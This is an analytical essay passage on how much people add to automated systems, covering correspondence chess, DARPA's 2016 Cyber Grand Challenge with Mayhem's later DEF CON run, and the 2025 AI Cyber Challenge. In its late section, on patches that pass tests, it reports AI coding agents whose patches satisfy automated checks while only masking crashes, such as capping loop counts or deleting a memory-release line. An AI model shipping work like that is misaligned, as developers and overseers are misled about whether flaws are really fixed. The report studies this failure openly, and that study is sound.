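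Several correspondence players have disagreed. Leonardo Ljubičić of Croatia, who won the 28th championship, gave ChessBase an interview titled "Better than an engine". According to Tim's summary in a mailing-list post recommending the interview, its message was that people still have something to add at correspondence time limits.

In an interview with Nastasio (2018), *Talking modern correspondence chess*, the former US correspondence champion Wolff Morrow described in more detail what a person might add to an engine. Before a game, he searched his opponent's past games for a favourite opening that nobody had tested properly. During the game, he sorted the possible moves by piece, played out the engine's suggestions and his own, and made the engine examine moves that had not yet been considered. He did not always choose the engine's top move. His rating of 2,514 did not come from superior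 hardware, since he was still using the computer he had bought in 2008.

A reader commented below the interview that nothing a player did could guarantee a win, so all that mattered was avoiding losses. Morrow similarly expected that players would soon be able to assemble a set of safe openings and never lose.

Edwards gives examples in which opening research did win. In a game against Carlos Cruzado Dueñas, a published opening book listed only castling on move 21, and engines of the time rated it highly because it kept an extra pawn. Edwards saw that the pawn was worthless because Black could set up a blockade that White couldn't break. He moved a rook instead, reached a winning ending, and won on move 77. Against the Russian champion Evgeny Lobanov in 2017, he had prepared a bishop move that seemed at first to lose a piece. He came up with the idea himself, and a deeper engine search confirmed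 it.

Both wins came before the strongest engines used neural networks, which learn to evaluate positions from large numbers of examples. Edwards thinks those engines have left few opportunities of this kind, and that the main remaining hope is slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are fixed. He tried this against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final. Edwards wanted to make Black push one pawn down the board, and needed 37 moves to get it to the right square. He believed he could force the next step too, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He changed plans and drew on move 119. The Spectator reports that he had spent thousands of hours trying to win the game.

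So the best-documented recent case of long-range human judgement ended in a draw, and both of the champion's wins were accidents. The Spectator found only one ordinary win in the event, by Osipov against Thomas Schwetlick, although CCLA's totals allow for two more. Osipov gave up a rook for a bishop on move 20 and later let his opponent promote a pawn to a queen while he played for checkmate. It is a fine game, but the moves don't reveal which ideas were Osipov's and which were his engine's.

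The 29th final is more encouraging for the players. Its top three finishers had seven of the 13 wins, all against opponents who finished eighth or lower. This suggests that the better players were beating weaker ones, but the argument is partly circular. When almost every game is a draw, a single loss is enough to send a player down the table, so the seven wins would look much the same if luck had decided them.

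Repeated success is better evidence. Dronov won the 22nd, 27th and 29th championships. If the same 17 equally good players had contested all eight finals from the 22nd to the 29th, the chance of at least one of them winning three or more would have been about 15%. So luck could explain Dronov's record, though skill seems more likely. But that skill could include buying better computers or having more patience, as well as judging positions.

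White's rising share of the wins fits the claims about opening research, but nearly perfect engines would also produce it by themselves, so it does not help much in choosing between the two readings. White won 60% of the decisive games in the first ten finals and 78% in the 26th to 31st. Research would favor White because the player with White has more say over the opening. Nearly perfect engines would favor White because it starts with a small advantage, and if the only decisive games are those in which an advantage grows unusually large, White will win most of them.

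### The draw ceiling

With draws as common as in the recent finals, even a real skill would barely show in a rating. Suppose a person improves an engine enough to win 2 games in every 100 against the same engine playing alone, draw the other 98 and never lose. The team scores 2 + 49 = 51 points, or 51%. The Elo formula, turned round to give a rating difference D from a score S, is

D = 400 × log10(S / (1 − S))

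A team that wins every decisive game and scores S = 0.51 has a D of about 7 points, roughly a fifth of the value of moving first.

In the next table, one side always wins three of every four decisive games and only the proportion of draws changes.

| Draws, % | Stronger side's score, % | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 70 |
| 90 | 52.5 | 17 |
| 98 | 50.5 | 3 |

A shrinking Elo lead may therefore reflect better defence by engines rather than worse help from people. The distinction may not matter to someone deciding whether to employ the person, but it does affect what we can conclude about human judgement from the chess record.

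An effect this small is very hard to detect. A player who wins 2% of games and never loses would go through a 16-game final without a win 72% of the time. Six wins and no losses would be fairly convincing, because two equal sides would split six decisive games 6–0 in either direction only about 3% of the time. But at a 2% win rate, six wins would take about 300 games, or nearly 19 world championship finals.

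A more basic problem is that the finals can show differences between the players but not how much people add to an engine, because every entrant is a person with engines. If each person improved on an engine by the same amount, they would draw with one another just as they do now, and the results would look the same as if none of them helped.

### The missing match

Correspondence championships do not include a current engine playing unaided with equal hardware and time. Some players may simply copy their engine's first choice, which would in effect make them unassisted engines, but nobody knows which players do this. In 2018 Morrow was confident that AlphaZero would not beat him at correspondence chess, but the prediction was not tested. He also doubted that Leela, then a new neural-network engine, would catch up with the knowledge stored in correspondence databases. Five years later Edwards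 named Leela as one of the engines that had transformed the game.

A fair match would be slow to run. The second of ICCF's two events has a limit of 700 days, and engines improve noticeably in that time. The organisers would have to stop the human side from upgrading its engine or let both sides upgrade together. They could reduce draws by starting games from risky, unbalanced positions, as the Top Chess Engine Championship does. If the team and the engine each played both sides of every position, neither would gain from the imbalance, and a person's help would be more likely to change a result.

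The 2017 freestyle table contains the closest comparison of the same machine with and without a person. Seven entrants played at least six games as centaurs and at least six with their engines alone, presumably with much the same equipment. They scored 37 points from 74 games (50%) as centaurs and 33½ from 65 (51.5%) with the engines alone. Three had a higher performance rating with a person involved and four without. However, the entrants chose their own modes and faced different opponents each time, and 139 games are far too few to reveal a gain of 7 points. A gain as large as the one ZackS seemed to get in 2005 would have been much easier to detect.

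## What happened when hacking machines first met human teams?

Chess engines could already beat grandmasters by 2005, when people with engines beat engines alone. Hacking machines were still much weaker than the best people when the two first competed, in Las Vegas in August 2016. The machine, Mayhem, had qualified the day before by winning DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a tournament for machines only.

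More than 100 teams signed up for the Cyber Grand Challenge. In a qualifying round in June 2015, their cyber reasoning systems had 24 hours to find and repair flaws in 131 programs. Seven teams reached the final on 4 August 2016. They came from universities, small companies and a large defence contractor, and ranged in size from two people to more than 20, according to Communications of the ACM.

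The final ran for 96 rounds and a little over nine hours, according to the times in Lunge Technology's archive of the event, *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Each system ran on 64 servers on a stage, with no network connection to the outside. Data could get out only on discs that a robot moved across the gap. The builders sat on couches nearby and could do nothing. In *Mechanical Phish*, Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018), whose system came third, compare the day to waiting outside an operating room.

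DARPA made the task easier by writing a small operating system for it, DECREE. Programs use system calls to ask the operating system to do things such as send data or open a file. Linux has more than 300 of these calls and DECREE has seven. Having fewer calls helps because many methods of analysing a program need a model of what each call does, and somebody has to write those models. DECREE programs also could not store files. Team Shellphish, who built Mechanical Phish, write in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017) that many of them thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the time.

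### One round of the final

Each round lasted at least five minutes and usually involved 15 programs. Each program provided a small network service, and each of the seven systems defended its own copy. The systems received only the compiled programs, not their source code.

A system first looked for flaws. Fuzzing, which runs a program on generated inputs, is fast but tends to get stuck at checks such as a password. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would lead the program down each path. It gets past such checks but becomes very slow on large programs, so the leading systems combined the two. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, reports that fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution 33%. The fuzzer often succeeded only because symbolic execution had already reached a promising part of the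 program. Brumley was chief executive of ForAllSecure, the company that built Mayhem.

The systems also received recordings of traffic to their services, which gave them realistic inputs to start from. Some programs, however, gave each visitor a random login code, so replaying an old recording produced only error messages. According to GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, another finalist, Xandra, compared the recorded replies with the new ones, guessed which string was the code, and substituted the current one.

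To prove a vulnerability in the final, an attacking system had to do more than simply crash the program. It had to either crash it with agreed values in two of the processor's registers, which stood in for taking control of the program, or read four bytes from a secret page of memory. The system uploaded its attack to the organisers, who ran it against the chosen rival up to ten times in the next round. Failed attacks carried no penalty, so a few systems sent speculative ones whenever they had nothing better. One system guessed the secret bytes at random and was right once.

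To defend a service, a system uploaded a repaired version of the program. The service was down for the next round, while every rival could download the new version and look for weaknesses. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, found that several teams had hidden back doors in their patches in case a rival copied one. Another team planted an obvious flaw that attackers could not reach on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it.

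Meanwhile the organisers sent each service ordinary requests to see whether it still worked, and measured how much time and memory it used.

### The price of a patch

Price and colleagues designed the scoring. For one service in one round, a system earned

points = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and depended on the worse of two measures, how well the service worked and how fast it ran. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the service that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals whose copies the system broke into. A system that did everything perfectly earned 400 points per service, and one that left a service alone earned 200, or 100 if a rival broke in.

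Suppose a service has ten rounds left and its defender has no working attack of its own, so evaluation stays at 1. The defender can leave the flawed program running or upload a patch that stops every attack.

| Choice | Points if rivals would break in every round | Points if they never would |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the flaw | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Patch, no slowdown | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Patch, availability 0.8 | 1,440 | 1,440 |
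| Patch, availability 0.5 | 900 | 900 |

The patched service earns nothing in the first round because it is down. In each later round, it earns 200 points times its availability. A patch that halves availability therefore earns 900 points over the ten rounds, less than the flawed program would earn if rivals broke into it every round. Even a perfect patch raises the score only if rivals would otherwise break in during at least three of the ten rounds.

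A patch could reduce a program's availability by adding a little running time or memory. The first 5% of either carried no penalty, but DARPA did not tell the teams how it would penalise anything above that. In the qualifier, availability had fallen to zero once a patch doubled a program's running time or memory. Price and colleagues point out that some of the programs were so small that one extra page of memory could have the same effect. Brumley says that if a Mayhem patch added more than 5% overhead, running the original buggy program might be the better choice.

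Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) describes how slow patches kept a good system out of the final. The company's entry found flaws in 65 of the qualifier's programs, the second-highest number, and scored 106 points by the company's own measurements, enough for second place. The company had expected its patches to add at most 33% to processing time, but DARPA's tools measured 76%. The official score was 21.36, which put the team ninth.

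Something similar probably happened on stage. Computerworld reports that Rubeus, the entry from the defence contractor Raytheon, slowed down after issuing a patch. In rounds 27 to 29 it scored 3,099 points, but it would have earned about 8,400 by leaving every program alone.

### The value of doing nothing

In *The Only Winning Move*, the blogger fuzyll (2016) used DARPA's published data to calculate that last figure, which is what an entrant would have scored by connecting no software. The final column below adds up the same round-by-round scores for the last 30 rounds.

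| System | Team | Points, all 96 rounds | Points, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | 80,467 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | 82,207 |
| *Doing nothing* | | *258,500* | *80,600* |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | 79,797 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 | 77,880 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | 78,751 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | 79,637 |
| Crspy | disekt | 236,248 | 72,035 |

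An entrant that did nothing would have come third and won $750,000. The estimate assumes that any attack that worked against one of the seven systems would also have worked against an untouched program. As fuzyll acknowledges, it may still be too generous, because some attacks may have failed only because all seven systems had already patched the flaw, and those might have worked on an entrant that never patched anything.

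Mayhem came close to testing the idea. During round 67, ForAllSecure told the referees that Mayhem should have been attacking every rival in every round and apparently wasn't. According to DARPA's *CFE Event Log* (2016), the referees found that Mayhem was still sending attacks but labelling them for programs that were no longer in play, including one that had left the contest in round 51. According to fuzyll, this happened because Mayhem took too long to receive data. The referees paused the game, tested their own equipment and found nothing wrong with it.

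ForAllSecure asked for a restart. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, was willing to allow it if every team agreed, but the teams voted it down. ForAllSecure's rivals had an obvious reason to refuse, and the rules supported their refusal because a restart would have been "human input into the autonomous system", according to the log.

In round 86, the referees noticed that Mayhem was still uploading valid patches, so the common description of it as switched off for the last 30 rounds is slightly too strong. But its uploads hardly affected the score. In all 24 rounds from 71 to 94, Mayhem scored exactly what fuzyll's do-nothing entrant would have.

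Mayhem lost very little by this. Over the last 30 rounds only Xandra outscored it, and Mayhem's lead over Xandra shrank from 9,746 points to 8,006. Mayhem had built that lead in the first 38 rounds, when it scored about 11,900 points more than an entrant that did nothing. It did not beat that benchmark in any of the remaining 58 rounds.

Doing nothing scored so well because the attackers were weak. An untouched service earned half the maximum score unless somebody broke into it, which by fuzyll's figures would have happened only about 18% of the time. By Price and colleagues' count, the systems proved 20 of the 82 programs vulnerable. A system that flawlessly patched each of the other 62 once would have lost 12,400 points to downtime, more than the gap between first and second place. Price and colleagues conclude that the systems should have waited for a successful attack before patching.

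Doing nothing would have earned 142,200 points instead of 258,500 if rivals had broken into every service in every round. In the qualifier, the organisers had discouraged inaction by testing each patch against attacks that the programs' authors had written, so an entrant that changed nothing scored zero. They dropped those tests for the final because they expected the patched programs to change too much for the prepared attacks to work. In hindsight, they think keeping the tests might have encouraged better defence. The blogger blames the incomplete systems rather than the rules.

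Mechanical Phish's result shows that the final ranking had little to do with skill at finding flaws. According to Team Shellphish, their system carried out more successful attacks than any other and had the fewest programs broken into, but lost points through game strategy. In rounds 40 to 42 alone, it fell almost 4,900 points behind an entrant that did nothing.

The failure in Mayhem was also hard to catch beforehand. DARPA let the teams practise against its real game server, but only in unannounced sessions of about half an hour, or five rounds. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say this was long enough to check that a system basically worked, but not that it would keep working. Mayhem's builders noticed the fault while the game was running. One person with permission to restart the machine could have done so at once, though nobody knows whether that would have fixed it.

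### Mayhem against human teams

The organisers of the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference, had already promised the winner a place. In the announcement by DARPA (2016), Walker said of Mayhem, "Any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking."

The organisers, a group called Legitimate Business Syndicate, changed their contest to suit the machine. All the programs ran on DECREE. Players normally manage their own servers and attack each other directly, but this time they uploaded patches and attacks to a central system, as the machines had done. A patch again cost a round of downtime and became available to every opponent. These were the standings once the organisers had corrected an error in how often they ran each attack, as given in LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016):

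| Place | Team | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PPP | 113,555 |
| 2 | b1o0p | 98,891 |
| 3 | DEFKOR | 97,468 |
| 10 | Shellphish | 78,044 |
| 14 | 侍 (Samurai) | 73,368 |
| 15 | Mayhem | 72,047 |

Mayhem finished last, 1,321 points behind the next team, though LegitBS say it pulled ahead of human teams many times, and Brumley says it was beating some of them on two of the three days. It scored 63% of the winner's total, but that probably overstates how well it did. The format still rewarded teams for keeping their services running, and the final the day before had shown that a machine could earn many points by doing little else.

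Several participants gave Vamosi their explanations in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, a ForAllSecure podcast. One reason was that the programs were harder. The captain of PPP, who had also worked on Mayhem, remembered the Cyber Grand Challenge as having roughly 100 programs of easy to moderate difficulty. DEF CON had a dozen at most, all very hard. This removed much of the machine's advantage, its ability to examine many programs at once.

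The other main problem was the connection between Mayhem and the game. DARPA feared leaks about its own server, so the DEF CON organisers had to build a separate one that was supposed to work the same way, and they had little chance to test it with Mayhem. The traffic records from the new server had the sender and receiver reversed, so an attack by PPP on Mayhem looked like an attack by Mayhem on PPP. The human players saw the mistake and mentally swapped the two, but Mayhem's software could not recognise an error in the game itself. It therefore could not learn from other teams' attacks, which are among the most valuable information in such a contest.

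Alex Rebert, who led the Mayhem team, spent a night during the contest fixing this, and Mayhem then found a few more crashes. DEF CON's rules were looser than DARPA's and allowed people to work alongside the machine, although Rebert says that some of them just sat there making sure it ran smoothly. So the last-placed entrant had human help on at least one night, with the kind of repair that the other finalists had refused to allow the day before. How many points the repair was worth is unknown.

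Mayhem did have at least one striking success. PPP had found a bug that let an attacker write a single zero byte just outside the memory a program was supposed to use. They could crash the program with it, but George Hotz, famous for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager, thought turning it into a working attack would be very tedious. While he was still trying, Mayhem used the same bug against PPP. Its attack replaced the last byte of a stored address with the zero, so the program soon restored the wrong values, which made a second step of the attack possible. Brumley thinks machines are good at keeping precise track of a program's state in this way, while people are better at deciding where to look and inventing new kinds of attack.

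### The tools on the human side

The human teams also used automated tools. Shellphish brought Mechanical Phish, the machine that had come third the day before, and Shoshitaishvili and colleagues describe it as a tool that assisted their players. The team had to improvise how its players would work with it, and Shellphish's public code for the project, *Mechanical Phish*, includes a component for human interaction "written under fire at DEFCON".

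PPP, the winners, had a small fuzzing system of their own, which one of their players told Vamosi was similar to Mayhem but less extensive. PPP also knew their opponent unusually well, because at least two of their players had helped build Mayhem and their faculty mentor, Brumley, was the head of ForAllSecure. They used some of Mayhem's patches because they knew that Mayhem did not put back doors in them, and they saw other teams copying the patches too.

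The remaining teams probably had some automation too. The organisers had published the machine interface in advance and encouraged everyone to build tools for it, and the qualifying contest had included DECREE programs to practise on. So the 2016 result is mainly evidence about mixed teams against a nearly unassisted machine, and we can't tell from it how the same people would have done without their tools.

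The DEF CON result also doesn't show how much the people added. Shellphish's machine had scored about 6% less than Mayhem in DARPA's final, but Shellphish finished about 8% ahead of Mayhem at DEF CON. The players may have made up for a weaker machine, but Mayhem also spent part of the contest misreading its traffic, and Shellphish were experienced enough that they might have come tenth, or higher, with no machine at all. When Vamosi asked about the tenth-placed team, Rebert said that with a hybrid it is hard to tell whether the people or the system deserve the credit. A year later, *Rise of the HaCRS* took up this problem by adding human helpers to an automatic system.

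## What did the AI Cyber Challenge show about working without people?

In 2025, nine years after Mayhem came last among human teams, DARPA held the final of a second contest for automatic systems, the AI Cyber Challenge. No human teams competed. Seven cyber reasoning systems spent about 143 hours finding and repairing flaws in real open-source software. According to *PatchIsland*, teams lost all access to their systems after deploying them, so one failure could disable a system for the rest of the contest.

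The fullest account is the joint study by Zhang and colleagues, who examined the code of all seven systems and the organisers' records, and held discussions with every team. The authors include staff of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the contest, and members of three finalist teams. One of those teams, Team Atlanta, won the contest and helped pay for the research. Outsiders could hardly have had the same access, but the study's explanation of why Team Atlanta won comes partly from the team itself.

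### The task

Forty-two teams entered the contest and seven reached the final. Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for language models. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winners' technical report, describes three unscored exhibition rounds in which builders could find and fix faults in their systems. Trail of Bits (2025) wrote on 2 July that the scored round was under way, and by then the builders could only wait.

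The organisers took the software from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. The 24 projects ranged from a library of 16,000 lines to Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million. The organisers planted most of the flaws themselves, modelling them on old ones, so that language models could not just reproduce answers from their training data. They wrote a new protocol handler for one of the five challenges that used curl, a program for transferring data, according to *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a post by curl's maintainer on daniel.haxx.se. Systems could also score for flaws that nobody had planted, under rules DARPA published beforehand.

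The systems faced 48 scored challenges. In 32 of them, a system received a recent set of changes to a project and had six hours to find and repair any flaws the changes had introduced. In the other 16, it had 12 hours to search the whole project. Each scored challenge came with at least one harness, a small program that feeds generated inputs to part of the software, so the systems did not have to work out how to run that part. The organisers excluded five other challenges from scoring because they had no harnesses.

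### How a system earned points

A system could submit four kinds of work.

| Submission | What it contains | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | An input that triggers the flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A change that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Report check | A verdict on whether a warning from a code-scanning tool is a real flaw | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A link between proofs, patches and reports about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

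The first three items earned full value if they arrived immediately and half at the deadline. Systems could revise bundles until the deadline without losing points for time, but one wrong link brought a penalty for the whole bundle. Zhang and colleagues explain that the weights reflected how much of a developer's time each item would save, or waste if it was wrong.

The organisers then multiplied the points for each challenge by a number that depended on accuracy. If r is the proportion of a system's submissions that were correct, the formula that Team Atlanta give is

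multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4

It matches the examples in the joint study, where 50% accuracy costs a system 6% of its points and 40% accuracy costs 13%.

Lacrosse came last, and its score is easy to work through because all its points came from one flaw. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, credits it with 1.68 points for a proof, 5.43 for a patch and 3.62 for a bundle, a total of 10.73. Its accuracy was 42.86%, so the total was multiplied by 1 − 0.5714^4, or 0.893, giving Lacrosse's official score of 9.59.

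Because the formula uses a fourth power, the first few mistakes barely lower a system's score. A system with four correct submissions on a challenge loses 0.16% of its points there after one wrong patch, 1.2% after two, and 13% after six. Since a correct patch earns at least 3 points, submitting one that has a reasonable chance of being right is usually worthwhile.

Theori, the company that built RoboDuck, allowed up to two patches without a proof for every patch with one, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, which draws on interviews from before the results. Team Atlanta's system could also write patches without proofs, but the team switched that off. By Team Atlanta's account, three of RoboDuck's unproven patches were correct, which would make them worth between 9 and 18 points together.

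Only 20 of the 63 counted patches from RoboDuck, Theori's system, were correct, and its accuracy penalty was 16.3 points. Without penalties, it would have come second, which paid $3 million. It finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits' Buttercup, and Theori won $1.5 million. Zhang and colleagues found that the wrong patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because RoboDuck generated many patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Guessing may therefore not have been the main cause of the wrong patches.

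The systems did not attack each other, but they could lower a rival's score. The organisers tested every patch against the proofs from all seven teams, and Trail of Bits designed Buttercup to submit proofs that might break other teams' patches.

### The results

These are the scores in the joint study, after accuracy penalties, with each team's spending on computing and language models.

| System | Team | Proofs | Patches | Report checks | Bundles | Total | Spending |
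|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | $103,300 |
| Buttercup | Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | $39,600 |
| RoboDuck | Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | $31,800 |
| FuzzingBrain | All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | $75,400 |
| Artiphishell | Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | $57,800 |
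| BugBuster | 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | $7,800 |

Together, the systems found 54 (86%) of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43 (68%). At the prize-giving, Carney gave these figures as 77% and 61%, based on a count of 70 planted flaws, and CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* repeated the percentages. The organisers later decided that there had been only 63. DARPA's corrected announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), wrongly describes the 68% as a proportion of the flaws the systems identified, of which they patched 80%.

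These totals count a flaw if any of the seven systems dealt with it. Atlantis, the best of them, had 43 correct proofs and 31 correct patches, some of which may have been for real flaws. Someone who installed only one system should therefore expect worse results than the headline percentages suggest.

In the semifinal a year earlier, the entrants had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The systems had clearly improved by the final, but the finalists also had larger budgets, controlled their own cloud computers, and could score for a patch without having proved the flaw themselves.

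DARPA also announced 18 real flaws, six in C projects and 12 in Java. The maintainers of one C project had found and repaired theirs in the meantime. The systems produced 11 patches for these flaws, all in Java, three of them without a proof. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched.

The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, down from two hours in the semifinal. This average counts only submitted patches, so it leaves out flaws that no system repaired.

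Carney puts the cost at about $152 per successful task, which could be a proof, a patch, a report check or a bundle. DARPA compares this with bug bounties, where companies pay people from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting flaws. The comparison makes the systems look cheaper than they were, because each of the seven teams could complete several successful tasks for the same planted flaw.

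The $152 figure is also hard to reproduce. At that rate, the teams' $359,000 in spending would mean about 2,360 successes. The accuracy figures in the joint study imply only about 430 correct submissions, not counting duplicates, or a little over $800 each. The official figure may include duplicates, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. Dividing the total spending by the 43 planted flaws that the systems patched gives about $8,300 per flaw, although that includes seven teams doing much of the same work.

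### Three designs

Team Atlanta describes Atlantis as a group of independent systems, three of which looked for flaws. The one for C compiled each project with a lot of added measuring code, which guides a fuzzer well but can break the build. The second did not change the build and relied more on language models, and the third specialised in Java. The three systems shared as little as possible, so that one could fail without stopping the others. For patches, Atlantis used eight agents of different designs and accepted the first patch that passed its checks.

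Buttercup followed a fixed workflow and used language models only where ordinary tools fell short. For example, a model wrote small Python programs that produced inputs in the right format to help a fuzzer get started. Four agents then worked on each patch in turn: one looked for the cause, one planned the repair, one wrote it, and one studied any failure and suggested corrections. Trail of Bits avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it thought cheaper ones could handle problems divided into small enough steps.

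RoboDuck gave its agents the most freedom. A scanning tool listed thousands of places that might contain a flaw, and agents worked out which were worth pursuing. One agent then tried to find an input that reached the suspicious code, and another tried to make that input cause a crash. If they failed, a fuzzer used their attempts as starting points. RoboDuck's list of suspected flaws also guided its patches, report checks and bundles.

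The final scores are a poor way to compare these approaches because two of the systems stopped making progress partway through. RoboDuck still scored more than Atlantis for proofs in Java, 31.6 points to 27.0. It also spent $11,500 on language models, while Buttercup, which made more limited use of them, spent $21,100. RoboDuck earned 6.6 points for every $1,000 of total spending, Buttercup 5.5 and Atlantis 3.8. These ratios may favour the systems that stalled, because the flaws they dealt with early could have been the cheaper ones.

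### Why Atlantis won

The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Atlantis scored in all of them, while Buttercup gained little after the third and RoboDuck little after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of Atlantis's lead came from its greater stability.

They suspect that the same Wireshark challenge stopped both systems. Wireshark had 47 harnesses, each taking up 20.9 gigabytes once compiled, so the whole set needed about a terabyte of disk space. A system that did not manage its disks carefully could fill them and crash. RoboDuck may have made the problem worse by not cleaning up after earlier challenges, since its logs show it still working on a first-phase challenge during the third phase. This remains a hypothesis because teams chose which logs to send to the organisers, and those logs contain too little information to prove it.

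Most of the other systems had serious faults as well:

- Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered.
- BugBuster scored more for proofs than any system except Atlantis, but a bug in how it submitted patches cost it most of the points it could have earned for them.
- Artiphishell ran with the wrong budget setting for its language models and spent only $2,900 on them.
- Atlantis itself failed on every challenge based on the Java project POI, which contained seven of the 63 planted flaws. It kept sending signals that it was running, but did no useful work.

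Atlantis also risked a much worse failure. To stop it from patching the harnesses, its builders had told it not to patch any file with "fuzz" in its path. In their final test, hours before the deadline, they noticed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the name of every project, so Atlantis would not have patched anything. They fixed the rule in time. None of the projects in the scored round had such a name, but the team could not have known that. Running several independent systems would not have helped, because this one rule could block every patch.

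### How far basic techniques would have gone

To find out how hard the challenges were, Zhang and colleagues tried simple methods on the same 63 flaws in a laboratory. Ordinary fuzzing, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours per harness, found 34 of them. A minimal patching agent from Atlantis correctly patched 31 flaws, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, correctly patched 33.

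The researchers conclude that a system that applied these techniques reliably under contest conditions would have finished in the top three. Nobody built such a system, and the task was easier in the laboratory. Each method had three attempts at every flaw, and the patching agents received the organisers' own proofs, so they did not have to find the flaws first. The 34 proofs and 31 patches would earn 254 points at full value but only half that if submitted at the deadline, while third place scored 210.7. The conclusion is plausible, especially as bundles would add points, but it depends on how quickly the system worked and how many of the 31 patched flaws it could find by itself.

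The finalists' more advanced methods found 22 flaws that the laboratory fuzzing missed, including 15 in the challenges that focused on recent changes. Zhang and colleagues credit most of these finds to language models. In some cases, a program decompressed its input or checked it against a text pattern before reaching the faulty code. A model can read the code and write an input that gets past such steps. All the systems missed two flaws in curl that took a series of exact cryptographic steps to trigger, probably because the models' small errors added up.

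The systems also missed some flaws that basic fuzzing could find. One flaw in systemd, a set of programs that manages Linux computers, caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof of a flaw 100 times by default, but some systems ran theirs only once and discarded a valid proof because it didn't cause a crash.

These laboratory results also date from an earlier generation of language models. The patching agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was available to the finalists. Zhang and colleagues note that models had become much better at finding and repairing flaws by early 2026, so a simple agent would probably solve more of the challenges now, though it would still need enough disk space.

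### Patches that pass the tests

An automatic system has to judge its own patches. It usually checks that the program still compiles, that the proof of the flaw no longer causes a crash, and that the project's tests pass. In the laboratory, Claude Code produced patches that passed these checks for 53 of the 63 flaws. Two security experts reviewed the patches and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of the minimal agent's 57 (46%).

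Many of the rejected patches stopped the crash without removing its cause. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent might limit the number of repetitions. Other patches blocked one route to a flaw but left another open, or changed what the program did. One patch to an image library produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. Another, in systemd, removed a line that released memory, so the program used more and more memory.

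Among the finalists that submitted more than a handful of patches and kept their accuracy high, Atlantis had an error rate of 16% and Buttercup had one of 21%. All 11 of Artiphishell's patches were correct, perhaps because it filtered them strictly and fuzzed each patched program for five minutes. Zhang and colleagues compare these rates with the laboratory ones as evidence that the finalists' extra checks helped. That seems likely, but the finalists' rates come from the contest's records of correct and incorrect submissions. If the contest's checks missed some of the faults the experts looked for, the true difference is smaller.

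Human review was also comparatively slow. The experts needed about one person-week to review each agent's patches, or about 45 minutes per patch assuming a 40-hour week. The finalists took about as long, on average, to submit a patch. Generating all of Claude Code's patches cost about $120.

### Where a person could have helped

No human or mixed team attempted the challenges, so the contest cannot show how much a person would have added to any of these systems, or whether the systems were better than people at the same work. The results do show specific moments when a person with access could have made a difference.

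An operator who noticed that Buttercup had stopped scoring could have restarted it, much as Mayhem's builders wanted to do in 2016. A restart alone might not have been enough if the disk was full, but Buttercup had used only $18,500 of its $85,000 computing budget by the end, which left plenty for more storage. RoboDuck had used $20,300. Someone watching BugBuster would have had a good chance of noticing that it had 41 correct proofs but almost no patches.

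These repairs would count as a human contribution, though they require skill in running a large computer system more than in finding security flaws. Better monitoring software might do the same job. Nobody can say how many points a repair would have earned, because the later challenges were different and a restarted system could have failed again.

Reviewing patches would have required security knowledge, but the scoring gave little reward for rejecting bad ones. Six of Atlantis's 37 counted patches were wrong, yet its accuracy penalties for the whole contest totaled only 0.4 points, so a reviewer who rejected those six without fixing them could have added almost nothing to its score. Correcting all six would have added 18 to 36 points, plus points for any bundles that depended on them.

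## How do AI agents place against human hacking teams today?

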